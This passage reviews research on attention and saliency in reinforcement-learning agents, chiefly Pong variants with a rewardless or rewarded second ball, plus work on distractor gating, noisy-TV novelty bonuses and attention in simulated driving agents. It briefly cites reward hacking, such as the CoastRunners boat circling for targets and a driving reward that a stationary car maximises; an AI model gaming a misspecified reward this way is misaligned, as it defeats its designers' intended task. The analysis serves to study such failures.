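The agent's attention to its own paddle rose at about the same time as its score. This evidence is only correlational, and in the 2024 versions the researchers picked out the period of improvement by hand, though the later paper finds the same order on its fixed set of inputs. A causal link is plausible, because an agent that ignores the position of its paddle can't reliably intercept a ball. A perturbation test would test this more directly. If hiding the paddle didn't lower the agent's score early in training but lowered it a lot later, the agent would have started to use the paddle's position in between.

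Beylier and colleagues suggest that attention goes first to objects whose movements are associated with reward. The ball is most directly associated with reward, because a point depends on which side it passes. The opponent's movements also predict points, since its program is designed to score. The agent's own paddle is the least associated with reward, so it comes last. This explanation is plausible, but the three versions do not test it. One test would be to make the opponent's paddle move at random, which should reduce attention to it if the explanation is correct. The opponent also stays level with the first ball, so a network can get the ball's height from either object, which could also explain why attention to the opponent's paddle rises early.

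### The profiles of trained agents

The researchers compared 50 trained agents per version. Agents trained on Baseline Pong and Distractor Pong attended most to the first ball, while those trained on Dual Pong attended most to the second. In the June 2024 analysis, the two paddles came next in every version, and Dual Pong agents also attended to the displayed scores. Agents trained on Distractor Pong kept attending to the second ball even though it had never brought them any reward.

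It is less clear how strongly Dual Pong agents favour the second ball. Beylier and colleagues call the preference slight in both 2024 versions, but in the later paper they write that these agents shifted their focus to the second ball. A small preference would fit the payoffs above, since an agent that usually wins its points loses little by taking the first ball.

To test whether the reward separates the profiles, Beylier and colleagues applied ANOSIM to the 100 agents from Distractor Pong and Dual Pong. They found $R=0.97$ with $p=0.01$, the lowest p-value their test could give. An $R$ of 0.97 means that a random pair of agents trained on different versions has more dissimilar profiles than a random pair trained on the same version about 98.5% of the time.

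The separation is almost complete, and with 50 agents per version, a few unusual training runs can't explain it. But ANOSIM compares whole profiles, so the balls may not account for all of it. Dual Pong agents' attention to the displayed scores also sets them apart.

### The Dual Ball Discrimination Test

A difference in saliency matters more if the agents also play differently. Beylier and colleagues checked this with the *Dual Ball Discrimination Test*, in which an agent can reach either ball but not both. They generated 100 trajectories with various starting positions and velocities. In each, the two balls reach the agent's side at the same time, further apart than the paddle is long. They ran 20 trained agents per version through all 100 trials and recorded which ball each agent hit.

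The reported result is the number of hits on the first ball divided by the number of hits on either ball. An agent that hits the first ball 60 times, hits the second 20 times and misses both 20 times scores 60/80, or 75%. The measure excludes trials without a hit, so it describes the agent's preference between the balls rather than its skill.

The agents most often hit the ball they attended to more. Distractor Pong agents preferred the first ball and Dual Pong agents the second, and the two groups formed separate clusters in a plot of ball choice against relative attention. Distractor Pong agents still hit the second ball in some trials. The researchers had predicted this from the attention that ball still received, and the test could have contradicted their prediction.

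The test supports a link between attention and ball choice across versions, but the evidence is weaker for individual agents. Changing the reward could affect attention and ball choice separately and still produce two clusters in the plot. A stronger test would measure whether, within one version, the agents that attend more to the second ball also hit it more often. The researchers describe the clusters but report no such correlation.

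In Distractor Pong, the share of test hits on the second ball does not measure how often the agents chase it in an ordinary game. In the June 2024 version, Beylier and colleagues write that these agents had an optimal score. Whenever the balls start towards the agent, an ordinary round opens with the same kind of choice as the test, and taking the second ball loses a point. Agents with an optimal score must therefore choose correctly almost every time. They probably make more mistakes in the test because it includes positions and velocities that rarely or never occur in normal play. Some hits may also be accidental, for example when an agent heads for the first ball too late and ends up in the path of the second.

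### When the displayed score changes the choice

In the saliency maps, Dual Pong agents appeared to attend to the displayed scores. This might have been an artefact of the maps, or the agents might have been using the digits. To test this, Beylier and colleagues repeated the ball test in the workshop version with all 861 combinations of scores, from 0 to 20 for the opponent and from 0 to 40 for the agent. Each of 50 agents faced the same 100 trajectories under every combination, for a total of 86,100 trials per agent.

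The digits affected which ball the agents hit. The researchers grouped the agents by their choices and found five clusters. Agents in one cluster mostly went for the first ball until their own displayed score approached 40, and then tended to switch to the second. In another cluster, the choice depended on whether the opponent's displayed score was above or below 10.

This is the best causal evidence in the experiment. The balls followed the same paths each time and only the digits changed, so the digits must have caused any systematic difference in choice. The size of the effect is harder to judge because the researchers standardised each agent's choices relative to its own average before grouping the agents. A preference for the first ball at a certain score means that the agent chose that ball more often than usual, which could be a shift from 50% to 90% or from 50% to 53%. The clustering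 method also produces groups from any data, so finding five clusters does not show that there are five distinct strategies.

Some of this behaviour may be sensible. At 40 points, the agent needs only one more to win, and the second ball provides it immediately. The scoreboard shows how close the game is to its end, but an observer who considered it irrelevant would have called the agent's attention to it misallocated.

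### Results with the other saliency methods

Beylier and colleagues recomputed the profiles of 50 agents per version using gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring. All three methods showed the same preferences as LRP, for the first ball in Distractor Pong and the second in Dual Pong. The profiles also remained consistent among agents trained on the same version. The blurring result is the strongest evidence of the three because blurring is the most independent method.

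The same ball gets more attention under all four methods, but the difference is clearest with LRP and smaller with the other three. The amount of attention left on the rewardless ball therefore depends on the method, and no single percentage for it would be meaningful.

The other methods may give higher values to the agent's displayed score because of spillover from its paddle. For Dual Pong, at least some of the attention to the digits must be real, because the experiment with different scores changed which ball agents hit, and spillover on a map can't do that. The researchers ran that experiment only on Dual Pong agents, so the disagreement between the methods remains unresolved for the other two versions.

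### More than the reward changes

Beylier and colleagues describe the three versions as having "identical visuals but distinct reward functions". Single frames from Distractor Pong and Dual Pong do look the same, but the second ball rebounds off the opponent's paddle in Distractor Pong and passes through it in Dual Pong. This affects how often the ball comes back to the agent and how predictable its path is. The agent also needs 41 points to win Dual Pong instead of 21, so games can last longer.

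A full comparison would combine both kinds of movement with both rewards:

| | Second ball rebounds off the opponent | Second ball passes through the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for the second ball | Distractor Pong | not among the three versions |
| +1 per hit, −1 per miss | not among the three versions | Dual Pong |

With only two of the four cells filled, the experiment can't separate the effect of reward from that of movement. If agents in the top right cell behaved like Distractor Pong agents, the shift would come from the reward. If they attended much more to the second ball, part of the shift would come from how the ball moves.

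Reward is still the more likely main cause. In Dual Pong, the second ball draws more attention than the first, which earns the same points in both versions. It is hard to see why passing through a paddle would make a worthless ball more influential than the one that decides the game. The agents' choices also follow the payoffs. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly secure, but $R=0.97$ measures the combined effect of everything that differs between the versions, and the share due to reward is unknown.

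Comparing Baseline Pong with Distractor Pong has the opposite limitation, because the reward function is the same in both but the picture gains a ball. The comparison shows that when a designer adds an irrelevant object, the first ball still receives the most attention, but the new object receives some too.

### What the colour swap can show

The two balls also differ in colour, so agents might favour one because it stands out. To test this, the researchers swapped the colours and trained 20 new agents per version. The new agents' profiles showed the same pattern as the original agents' profiles, with Distractor Pong agents attending more to the first ball and Dual Pong agents to the second.

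This result shows that the colours did not determine which ball the agents came to favour. In the main text, Beylier and colleagues go further, writing that swapping the colours did not alter the preferences found in the ball test, and that the agents' choices therefore reflect learned relevance and not low-level cues. The appendix they cite for this reports only attention profiles for the agents trained with swapped colours, not their ball choices.

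Ball choices from those agents would not have settled the matter either, because the agents had the chance to learn the new colours. Suppose an agent learns to go for the lighter ball because it earns points. If the colours were swapped from the start, a new agent would learn to go for the darker ball. In the test, both agents would prefer the ball that earns points while relying entirely on its shade. To find out whether a trained agent recognises the ball by its shade, researchers would need to swap the colours only during the test. An agent that relies on shade would then go for the wrong ball.

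The swap also changed the agent's input very little. One ball is light grey, with RGB values of (236, 236, 236), and the other is yellow, at (255, 255, 0). The software converts each frame to greyscale before the network receives it. The usual formula weights red, green and blue by 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114, which gives the balls brightness values of 236 and about 226, a difference of only about 10 on a 255-level scale. A network can learn to use such a difference, but the control gives little evidence of what would happen if one ball were much more conspicuous than the other.

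The balls differ only slightly in shade, so it is also unclear how the agents tell them apart. In Dual Pong, an agent could identify the second ball by its movement once it has passed through the opponent. In both versions, the opponent's paddle stays level with the first ball, so an agent could watch the paddle to identify the right ball. Its attention profile would look much the same if it were instead watching the paddle to aim past it.

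### In what sense the strategies are unintended

Beylier and colleagues present the experiment as evidence that attention profiles can uncover unintended strategies that arise from the reward design. Whether the experiment shows this depends on what the designer wanted, and the answer differs between the two versions.

In Distractor Pong, the reward is correct if the aim is to win at Pong with the first ball. It has no term for the second ball, so hitting that ball does not change the reward. The reward is misspecified only if the designer also wanted the paddle to avoid the second ball. Chasing the second ball is not reward hacking, because it earns no reward. When the agent has to choose between the balls, going for the second is a mistake that loses a point. The attention that remains on the second ball can be called misallocated, since the intended strategy does not need it, but it is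 not an unintended strategy in the sense used here, which must be a way of earning reward.

In Dual Pong, the researchers added a reward for favouring the second ball to teach the agents a different behaviour, and the agents learned it. The same behaviour would be unintended if a designer wanted a strong Pong player and had added points for the second ball only as a bonus. An agent that let the first ball pass to collect the bonus would resemble the boat that circled for targets in CoastRunners. Its attention profile would be identical under both designers, so someone could use the profile to find a fault only if they had already decided which ball should matter.

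The choices that depend on the displayed score come closest to an unintended strategy. None of the game's rules required the agents to pick a ball according to the score, and the researchers looked for this behaviour because the attention profile had led them to the digits. The profile could not show how the agents used the digits. The researchers learned this from the ball test, which also showed that different agents used them in different ways.

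Beylier and colleagues go further and call attention profiles an early safeguard against unintended strategies. To be one, a profile measured partway through training would have to predict what the agent does later. They have the attention curves needed to check this, but they gave the ball test only to fully trained agents.

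## Why an object that earns nothing keeps attention

The trained agents of Beylier and colleagues still attended to the second ball in Distractor Pong, even though hitting it never earned anything and chasing it could lose them a point. Reward changes a network only through the actions the agent takes, so a network can keep responding to an object as long as the response rarely changes an action. A small model shows how strongly reward discourages such a response and when reward stops discouraging it.

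### A model with two inputs

The two-input policy from the background section is enough to show why an object that earns nothing can keep attention, though it is an illustration and not a published result. The agent moves up with probability $\sigma(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)$, and each input is +1 or −1 equally often. The right move is up when $x_1$ is +1 and down when it is −1, while $x_2$ is the distractor. The agent earns +1 for a right move and −1 for a wrong one.

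Let $z=x_1x_2$, which is +1 when the two inputs agree and −1 when they differ, and let $c$ be its mean. If $c=0$, the distractor contains no information about the right move. If $c=1$, it always agrees with $x_1$. The expected reward is

$$J=\mathbb E\left[\tanh\frac{w_1+w_2z}{2}\right]$$

and its slope with respect to the distractor's weight is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_2}=\frac14\left[(1+c)\,\mathrm{sech}^2\frac{w_1+w_2}{2}-(1-c)\,\mathrm{sech}^2\frac{w_1-w_2}{2}\right]$$

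The function $\mathrm{sech}^2$ equals 1 at zero and shrinks quickly as its argument grows. The slope for $w_1$ is the same expression with a plus sign in the middle. Training moves each weight in proportion to its slope, so we can think of the slope as a push on the weight.

When both weights are zero, the push is $1/2$ on $w_1$ and $c/2$ on $w_2$. A distractor that agrees with the right input in three frames out of four ($c=0.5$) therefore gains influence half as fast as the right input at first. The distractor causes no reward and gains attention only because it correlates with the right input.

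Now suppose that $c=0$ and the distractor already has a weight of 0.5. How hard training pushes to remove it depends on how good the agent is:

| | Beginner ($w_1=1$) | Competent agent ($w_1=6$) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward with the distractor's weight at 0.5 | 0.440 | 0.9944 |
| Expected reward with that weight at 0 | 0.462 | 0.9951 |
| Push on the distractor's weight | −0.086 | −0.0026 |

The push is about 34 times weaker in the competent agent because that agent makes a wrong move only about once in 360 moves, which leaves very little to correct. The distractor's weight is still 8% of the combined size of the two weights. Measuring attention could detect that 8%, even though removing the distractor's weight would raise the expected reward by less than a thousandth.

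This does not yet explain how a competent agent came to have the weight. If the beginner in the table keeps training with $c=0$ and follows the expected push exactly, its distractor's weight falls to about 0.006 by the time $w_1$ reaches 6, so the early pressure is strong enough to remove nearly all of it. For the weight to persist, something must keep it high until the agent plays well.

A lasting correlation does this. For large $w_1$, the push on $w_2$ vanishes when

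$$w_2=\frac12\ln\frac{1+c}{1-c}$$

With $c=0.5$, the weight settles near 0.55. If the correlation then disappears because the agent now plays differently and reaches different situations, the remaining push is only a few thousandths, so the weight barely changes. Random variation between training batches could also leave some weight on a distractor late in training.

### Four explanations for the second ball

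Weak pressure is consistent with what is known about the trained agents. Distractor Pong agents reached an optimal score, so reward put little pressure on them to change further. But in the model, weak pressure seems only to preserve existing attention, so it doesn't explain where the attention came from.

Correlated movement may be one source of this attention. The balls start each round moving at equal speeds in opposite vertical directions, so their heights at first mirror each other, and a network can calculate either from the other. In the model this corresponds to $c=-1$, which pushes $w_2$ towards negative values as hard as it pushes $w_1$ towards positive ones. The second ball also shows how soon the first will arrive. The correlation must weaken once a paddle has returned one ball and not the other, so its average over a game is unknown.

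The balls also look alike once the software has converted the frames to grey. Their brightness values, estimated only from the published colours, are about 226 and 236. The network begins with three convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position on the screen. If the estimate is right, a filter that responds to the first ball will respond to the second at about 96% of the strength. Unlike the two-input model, the real network then has no separate weights for each ball, so learning to detect one also teaches it to detect the other. Later layers must separate them by movement or by the slight difference in shade. This agrees with the finding that attention to the two balls hardly differed early in training.

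Finally, some of the attention may be measurement error, since layer-wise relevance propagation can assign relevance to an object whose effects the network has learned to cancel out. This error can't easily explain all of the attention, because Distractor Pong agents sometimes hit the second ball in the ball-choice test, although some of those hits may have been accidental.

The most plausible account combines two of these explanations: the resemblance between the balls gives the second one its influence early on, and weak pressure leaves part of that influence in place. The published data can't confirm this. Each explanation does predict a different result if researchers change one thing:

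| Explanation | Change to make | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Weak pressure | Continue training competent agents with a small penalty on the second ball's influence | The attention disappears and the score stays the same |
| Correlated movement | Train new agents with the second ball launched in a random direction of its own | They attend to it less than the original agents |
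| Confusion of the balls | Train new agents with a second ball of a clearly different shade or shape | They attend to it less, after subtracting the attention of untrained networks |
| Saliency error | Move the second ball in frames shown to trained agents and record their action probabilities | The probabilities barely change, although the map highlights the ball |

The subtraction in the third row is necessary because an object's appearance affects the attention measured on it before any learning, as the enlarged ball showed. Several causes may act together, so the second and third changes should be tested jointly, by training agents on all four combinations of mirrored or independent movement and similar or distinct balls. The test in the last row takes little effort and should come first, because if moving the second ball changed nothing, there would be no attention to explain.

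### Irrelevant features and spurious ones

Song and colleagues introduced the concept of *observational overfitting* in 2020, which covers a wider form of this problem. It concerns environments with the same rules and rewards but different pictures, such as game levels that differ only in their artwork. An agent overfits in this sense if it does well on the pictures it trained on but badly on new ones.

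*Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues, 2024) separates two causes. An agent may encode *irrelevant* features alongside the ones it needs, like a self-driving car that registers the make of every other car and makes mistakes when it meets a new model. Or it may encode *spurious* features in place of the ones it needs, like a robot that steers by background landmarks and never learns to recognise obstacles.

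To tell the two apart, they divide the network into a recognition part $\rho$, which turns the picture into a short internal description, and a decision part $\pi$, which turns the description into an action. *Regret* is the value an agent misses compared with the best possible agent. With $V$ for the expected discounted return, the regret of an agent $(\rho_0,\pi_0)$ splits into two terms:

$$R^{\text{rec}}=\max_{\rho,\pi}V(\rho,\pi)-\max_{\pi}V(\rho_0,\pi),\qquad R^{\text{dec}}=\max_{\pi}V(\rho_0,\pi)-V(\rho_0,\pi_0)$$

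Decision regret is the loss that a better decision part could avoid using the same description. Recognition regret is the loss that would remain even with the best decision part, because the description lacks information it needs. To estimate both in a new environment, the researchers retrain only the decision part there. The improvement estimates decision regret, and the remaining gap to an agent trained there from scratch estimates recognition regret.

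They demonstrated the difference in small mazes where the agent must fetch a key and open a locked door at the north end, centre or south end of a wall. In training, the colour of the key and door always matched the door's location. In the test, both were grey. One agent saw everything, a second had the colours hidden from it, and a third had the door hidden, which left colour as the clue to its location. The rewards are scaled so that regret is at most 1:

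| Agent | Regret in training | Regret in the test | Recognition part | Decision part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees everything | 0.002 | 0.911 | 0.264 | 0.647 |
| Colours hidden | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Door hidden | 0.070 | 0.837 | 0.607 | 0.230 |

The agent that saw everything was almost perfect in training but failed in the test. Most of its loss was decision regret, so its internal description usually still contained the door's location, but the decision part had not learned to ignore the colour. For the agent without the door, most of the loss was recognition regret, because its description had nothing to replace the colour. The split between the two kinds of regret is not clean, however. The paper gives a spread of 0.388 around a recognition regret of 0.264 for the agent that saw everything, so individual agents must have differed a great deal.

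The experiment also shows that leftover attention can be harmless in training but hurt performance later. In the first agent's training mazes, colour and location always agreed, so no training score could have revealed the dependence. This corresponds to $c=1$ in the two-input model, where both weights grow at the same rate.

The second ball in Distractor Pong looks more like the irrelevant kind, since agents that track the first ball well enough to score optimally don't need it. Researchers could use the regret measures to check this by testing the trained agents in a version where the second ball starts in an independent direction. If the score dropped and retraining only the last layers restored it, the problem would be in how the network uses its representation of the screen. If retraining those layers did not help, the network would have been relying on the second ball to locate the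 first.

### Whether reward can select the inputs by itself

If reward does so little to teach an agent to ignore a distractor, the agent might need a separate training objective. Senapati and Hanna (2026), in *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, tested whether a change to the network could work instead. They gave each input variable a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the network multiplies the variable by. The gates start at 0.5 and do not vary from one moment to the next. Training adjusts them using only the ordinary reinforcement learning loss.

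The experiments covered 12 simulated movement tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard benchmark, with ten training runs per method. The agents received measurements of the simulated body instead of pictures. Senapati and Hanna added 40 useless variables to these measurements, of which 20 were random noise and 20 were fixed functions of the agent's last action. Agents without gates did consistently worse than agents that received only the useful variables. Adding gates made up much of the difference under three learning algorithms.

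The gates also show what the agents learned to ignore. On a reaching task that the agents mastered, all but two of the gates moved close to 0 or 1. On a harder swimming task, they stayed at intermediate values, although useful variables still ranked above useless ones. When Senapati and Hanna trained one set of gates on both the policy loss and the critic loss, the gates degenerated and returns fell to almost zero. Training the gates on either loss alone worked. The two losses evidently push the gates in conflicting directions, which matters for Pong agents whose policy and critic share most of their layers.

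Part of the paper explains why useless inputs do harm even with unlimited data. A linear model learns to predict $Y=mX+k$ from $X$ and a distractor $D$, which is independent of both and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let $w_0$ be the model's constant term, $w_D$ the distractor's weight and $\eta$ the step size. The expected updates are

$$w_0\leftarrow w_0-\eta\left(w_0+\frac{w_D}{2}-k\right),\qquad w_D\leftarrow w_D-\eta\left(\frac{w_0}{2}+\frac{w_D}{3}-\frac k2\right)$$

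With both weights starting at zero, the first step moves $w_0$ by $\eta k$ and $w_D$ by half as much. The distractor gains weight although it has no relation to $Y$, because its average is $1/2$ and it can stand in for part of the constant. Its weight eventually returns to zero, but slowly. Solving the two equations shows that the part of the error that lasts longest shrinks by a fraction of $0.066\eta$ per step, about 15 times slower than the $\eta$ per step without a distractor.

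The effect depends on that non-zero average. If $D$ were centred on zero, the two updates would no longer influence each other and the distractor would gain no influence. Images could cause the same problem, since pixel brightness is never negative. This is another way an object can gain influence early in training without helping to predict the right action.

The answer to Senapati and Hanna's question is therefore a qualified yes, because architecture and reward can suffice when the same input variables are always useless. In Pong, a given pixel shows the first ball in one frame, the second in another and empty field in most, so a fixed gate per pixel can't remove the second ball, and the gate would have to depend on the picture.

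Pham, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *DeGuV*, trained such a gate for robot arms. Their network computes a mask from a depth image, which records how far away things are, and uses it to black out parts of the colour image. The network learns the mask only from reward, through the critic's loss. They argue that distractions do not affect the best achievable value of an action, so minimising the critic's error also teaches the agent to mask them. This argument establishes that masking a distraction does no harm, but not that training will produce the mask. In the two-input model, the pressure to produce it fades as the agent improves. DeGuV adds pressure by randomly altering the colour images during training, so that a network which relies on the background keeps making errors.

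### The noisy TV, where the useless object is rewarded

A different failure can look the same on a saliency map. Where rewards are rare, designers often add a novelty bonus, such as one proportional to the agent's error in predicting the next observation. The bonus leads the agent to explore, and it normally shrinks as the agent learns to predict a place. It doesn't run out in the well-known *noisy TV* example, where a screen in the environment shows random images that the agent can never predict. The agent may therefore stay in front of the screen indefinitely.

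The noisy TV is useless for the designer's task, but unlike the second ball in Distractor Pong, it earns a bonus under the reward function used to train the agent, so attending to it is correct under that function. The reward is misspecified, and the remedy is to change the bonus. Teaching the agent to ignore objects that earn nothing would not help, because the TV does earn reward.

The two-input model shows how hard it is to tell the cases apart by their weights. Let the distractor be uncorrelated with the right move, and add a bonus of $b$ whenever the agent's move matches $x_2$, with a penalty of $b$ when it doesn't. The push on $w_2$ is then

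$$\frac14\left[(1+b)\,\mathrm{sech}^2\frac{w_1+w_2}{2}-(1-b)\,\mathrm{sech}^2\frac{w_1-w_2}{2}\right]$$

This is the earlier formula with $b$ in place of $c$, and the same holds for $w_1$. A bonus of 0.5 for following a useless object therefore produces the same weights throughout training as a correlation of 0.5 between the object and the right move. An attention profile could not distinguish an agent with a faulty reward from one that had learned a spurious cue. To tell them apart, someone would have to inspect the reward function, or break the correlation and see whether the agent's reward falls.

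### Adding the missing pressure

The simplest way to remove a distractor is to penalize attention. Suppose that training in the two-input model also subtracts $0.01\times(|w_1|+|w_2|)$ from the expected reward. The penalty pushes each weight towards zero with a constant force of 0.01, which does not fade as the agent improves. The right input's weight stops growing at about 5.3, where the push from reward equals the push from the penalty. At that point reward pushes the distractor's weight up with a force of only $0.01c$, which is weaker than the penalty unless the correlation $c$ is perfect, so the weight falls to zero. The penalty also makes the agent slightly less decisive, and its expected reward stops at 0.990 instead of approaching 1.

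Two recent methods for learning from images add pressure in more elaborate ways. Lee, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaze on the Prize*, use differences in return. If two similar views lead to different returns, whatever distinguishes the views is probably relevant. Their agent has a movable "gaze", a single bell-shaped region described by five numbers, and the network amplifies what lies inside it relative to the rest. During training, the method stores up to 100,000 past views with the returns that followed. It repeatedly picks one of them as an anchor, finds its 16 nearest neighbours, and selects one neighbour with a higher return and one with a lower return. It then adjusts the gaze to reduce

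$$\max\bigl(0,\;D(z_a,z_+)-D(z_a,z_-)+\alpha\bigr)$$

where $z_a$, $z_+$ and $z_-$ are the gaze-weighted descriptions of the anchor, the better and the worse view, $D$ is a measure of how much two descriptions differ, and $\alpha$ is a margin. The loss reaches zero when the gaze falls on something that separates the worse view from the other two.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on robot manipulation tasks from the ManiSkill3 benchmark, with three training runs per condition. The largest gain was on a cube-poking task, where the agent needed 2.52 times fewer steps than the baseline to reach a 50% success rate. The method hardly helped on two easy tasks. Only the full method exceeded a 50% success rate in lifting a peg upright.

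The cluttered versions most resemble the problem of the second ball. In one of them, the agent must push a T-shaped block among irrelevant objects. An agent whose gaze was trained by reward alone did worse on this task than an agent with no gaze, while the agent with the extra loss could learn it. The attention mechanism was therefore not enough without the extra loss. This evidence about attention is indirect, because the benchmark measures success and not how much the agent attended to the clutter.

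Together, the gaze and the extra loss reduce the number of training steps per second by about a third, mostly because of the gaze. On the uncluttered block-pushing task, the method still reached 50% success in 0.80 times the baseline's running time. Applying the loss only every second or fourth iteration raised the running time to 1.15 and 1.16 times the baseline's, although Lee and colleagues describe these settings as favourable too. The method also requires returns that vary, because if nearly every episode earns the same, there are no better and worse neighbours to compare. Lee and colleagues suggest adding curiosity-driven objectives where rewards are rare, but an objective that rewards unpredictability would bring back the noisy TV problem, and the agent would learn to keep its gaze on the screen.

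*TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) builds on DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and practises inside it. DreamerV3 trains its model partly by reconstructing the whole picture, so the model must represent the background as well. TaskSense divides each picture into 8 by 8 patches, assigns each patch an attention value and reconstructs only what remains after this filter. A penalty on the average attention value constantly pushes the filter to remove more. To prevent the filter from removing everything, the network must also infer the agent's last action from the change between two filtered pictures.

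Islam and Huber compared the two agents on six movement tasks, first with the normal static background and then with a new photographic background at every step. They trained five agents per condition. The average returns, rounded to whole numbers, were:

| Task | DreamerV3, normal | TaskSense, normal | DreamerV3, distracting | TaskSense, distracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 849 | 865 | 125 | 140 |
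| Cheetah Run | 885 | 755 | 267 | 402 |
| Hopper Hop | 266 | 221 | 1 | 2 |
| Walker Stand | 977 | 977 | 966 | 972 |
| Walker Walk | 963 | 959 | 738 | 894 |
| Walker Run | 724 | 474 | 286 | 531 |
| Mean | 777 | 708 | 397 | 490 |

With distracting backgrounds, TaskSense scores higher than DreamerV3 on every task and its mean is about 23% higher, though nearly all of the gain comes from three tasks. Without distractions, its mean is about 9% lower. Islam and Huber describe TaskSense as matching DreamerV3 there, which is generous, since it scores lower on four of the six tasks and a third lower on Walker Run. The filter may remove something useful when there are no distractions, much as the penalty in the two-input model also holds back the right input. But that can't explain why TaskSense did better on Walker Run with distractions than without, so some of these differences may be chance. The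 results table gives no measure of spread.

### Errors that come with the guidance

A method guided by return can filter out an object that doesn't affect the return, but it can't detect when an object affects the return only because the reward is wrong. In CoastRunners, two similar views of the lagoon would lead to very different returns depending on whether the boat went on to hit the three targets. Gaze on the Prize would learn from such pairs to focus on the targets and ignore the rest of the course. The same process would push it to favour the second ball in Dual Pong, whether or not the designer had intended the bonus.

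Spurious cues can also keep attention. In the training mazes, any two views with doors in different locations also had keys of different colours, so comparing returns would have favoured the colour as much as the location. Likewise, the penalty in the two-input model can't separate two inputs that always agree. Separating such cues requires training situations in which they differ.

TaskSense avoids errors in the reward to the extent that predicting actions steers its attention. But it assumes that the features which reveal an agent's actions are also the ones that matter for long-term reward, and Islam and Huber acknowledge that this may not be true. In Pong, for example, the movement of the agent's own paddle reveals its last action almost completely, so the action-prediction objective alone would not train the network to keep attending to the ball.

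Removing leftover attention would still make attention profiles easier to interpret. If an agent no longer attended to objects that earn nothing, the objects it did attend to would be more likely to affect or predict reward. A designer who saw the boat's attention concentrated on three targets would have good reason to suspect a flaw in the scoring. But the absence of attention on distractors would not by itself show that the agent was racing.

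## Driving agents trained with three rewards

Simulated driving is a more realistic test than Pong of whether reward shapes attention. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) compared driving agents trained with three different rewards on the same recorded traffic. The agents have a built-in attention layer, whose weights the researchers could read directly. The study compared only one agent per reward, whereas the Pong experiment used 50 per version.

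### The agents and their input

The agents drive in V-Max (Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues, 2025), a simulation framework that replays real traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. In each scenario, the car first repeats one second of the human driver's recorded trip. The agent then controls acceleration and steering for up to eight seconds, making ten decisions per second. Other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the agent does. The drive ends if the car collides, leaves the road or runs a red light.

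The agent receives no camera images. Its input consists of 280 *tokens*, short lists of numbers that each describe one thing, such as the position and speed of one vehicle at one moment:

| Category | Tokens | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Own vehicle | 5 | its last 5 time steps |
| Other road users | 40 | the 8 nearest, over 5 time steps |
| Road geometry | 200 | sampled points of the road |
| Traffic lights | 25 | 5 lights over 5 time steps |
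| Route | 10 | points along the planned route |

The network uses the Perceiver architecture. It has 16 learned vectors, called latents, each of which forms its own weighted mixture of the 280 tokens. The layer turns scores into weights in the usual way. The score of token $i$ is $q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{16}$, where the network computes the query vector $q$ from the latent and the key vector $k_i$ from the token.

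Further layers process the 16 mixtures before the network chooses an action. Benabdelouahad and colleagues averaged the weights from the first of these mixing steps over the latents and summed them by category. This average can hide a latent that specialises in one category. If one latent gave all its weight to other road users and the remaining 15 gave them none, the category would receive only 6.25% of the average weight.

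### Three nested rewards

Each reward contains all the terms of the one before it. With $\mathbb 1$ equal to 1 when the condition in its subscript holds and 0 otherwise, the rewards at each time step are:

$$r^{\text{basic}}=-\mathbb 1_{\text{collision}}-\mathbb 1_{\text{off-road}}-\mathbb 1_{\text{red light}}$$

$$r^{\text{minimal}}=r^{\text{basic}}-0.2\,\mathbb 1_{\text{off-route}}+0.2\,\mathbb 1_{\text{progress}}$$

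$$r^{\text{complete}}=r^{\text{minimal}}+0.2\,\mathbb 1_{\text{comfort}}-0.1\,\mathbb 1_{\text{speeding}}-0.2\max\left(0,\,1-\frac{\text{TTC}}{1.5}\right)$$

TTC is the time to collision, the number of seconds until the car would hit another road user if both kept their current velocity. The last term is zero when TTC is at least 1.5 seconds and grows as TTC falls below that. At 0.75 seconds, the agent loses $0.2\times(1-0.5)=0.1$ per step.

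Agents trained with the basic (96.7%), minimal (97.3%) and complete (97.4%) rewards have nearly the same accuracy, averaged over three training runs each. Accuracy here is the share of drives without a collision, an off-road event or a red-light violation, so it doesn't measure whether the car makes progress. Charraut and colleagues found that agents with the basic reward covered on average 79% of the human driver's distance, while those with the minimal reward covered 165%.

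The difference arises because the basic formula has no positive term, so a car that never moves earns the highest possible return, zero, unless something hits it. If the designer wants the car to reach a destination, this reward is misspecified. A simple measure of distance reveals the fault, which accuracy would not.

### A closed budget of attention

Because the weights add up to one, they form a closed budget, in which a category can gain weight only if others lose it. The researchers report these averages:

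| Category | Share of tokens | Basic | Minimal | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route | 3.6% | 7.1% | 33.5% | 16.4% |
| Other road users | 14.3% | not reported | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| Road geometry | 71.4% | 63.2% | 42.7% | 52.1% |
| Own vehicle and traffic lights (remainder) | 10.7% | not reported | 19.6% | 25.9% |

Road geometry receives the most attention partly because it has 200 of the 280 tokens. To correct for this, Benabdelouahad and colleagues divide each category's share of attention by its share of tokens, so a category scores 1 if the layer spreads its attention evenly across tokens. For the complete agent, the road scores $52.1/71.4=0.73$ and the route scores $16.4/3.57=4.6$. A route token therefore receives, on average, about six times as much attention as a road token, although the road receives over three times as much as the route in total.

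The same calculation gives $5.6/14.3=0.39$ for other road users, which is lower than the figure for the road. This seems at odds with the researchers' finding that, in dangerous moments, individual road-user tokens received five to eight times as much attention as road tokens. That finding comes from a drive labelled s002, where the complete agent gave other road users 14.4% of its attention even when there was no danger, far above its average of 5.6%.

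Category size doesn't bias the comparison between the two agents, because both receive the same number of tokens of each kind. Benabdelouahad and colleagues take the normalisation as confirmation that the differences between rewards are not artefacts of category size, but it can't confirm this. It divides both agents' values by the same number, which leaves the ratio between them unchanged. The minimal agent gives the route 2.0 times as much attention as the complete agent before and after normalisation.

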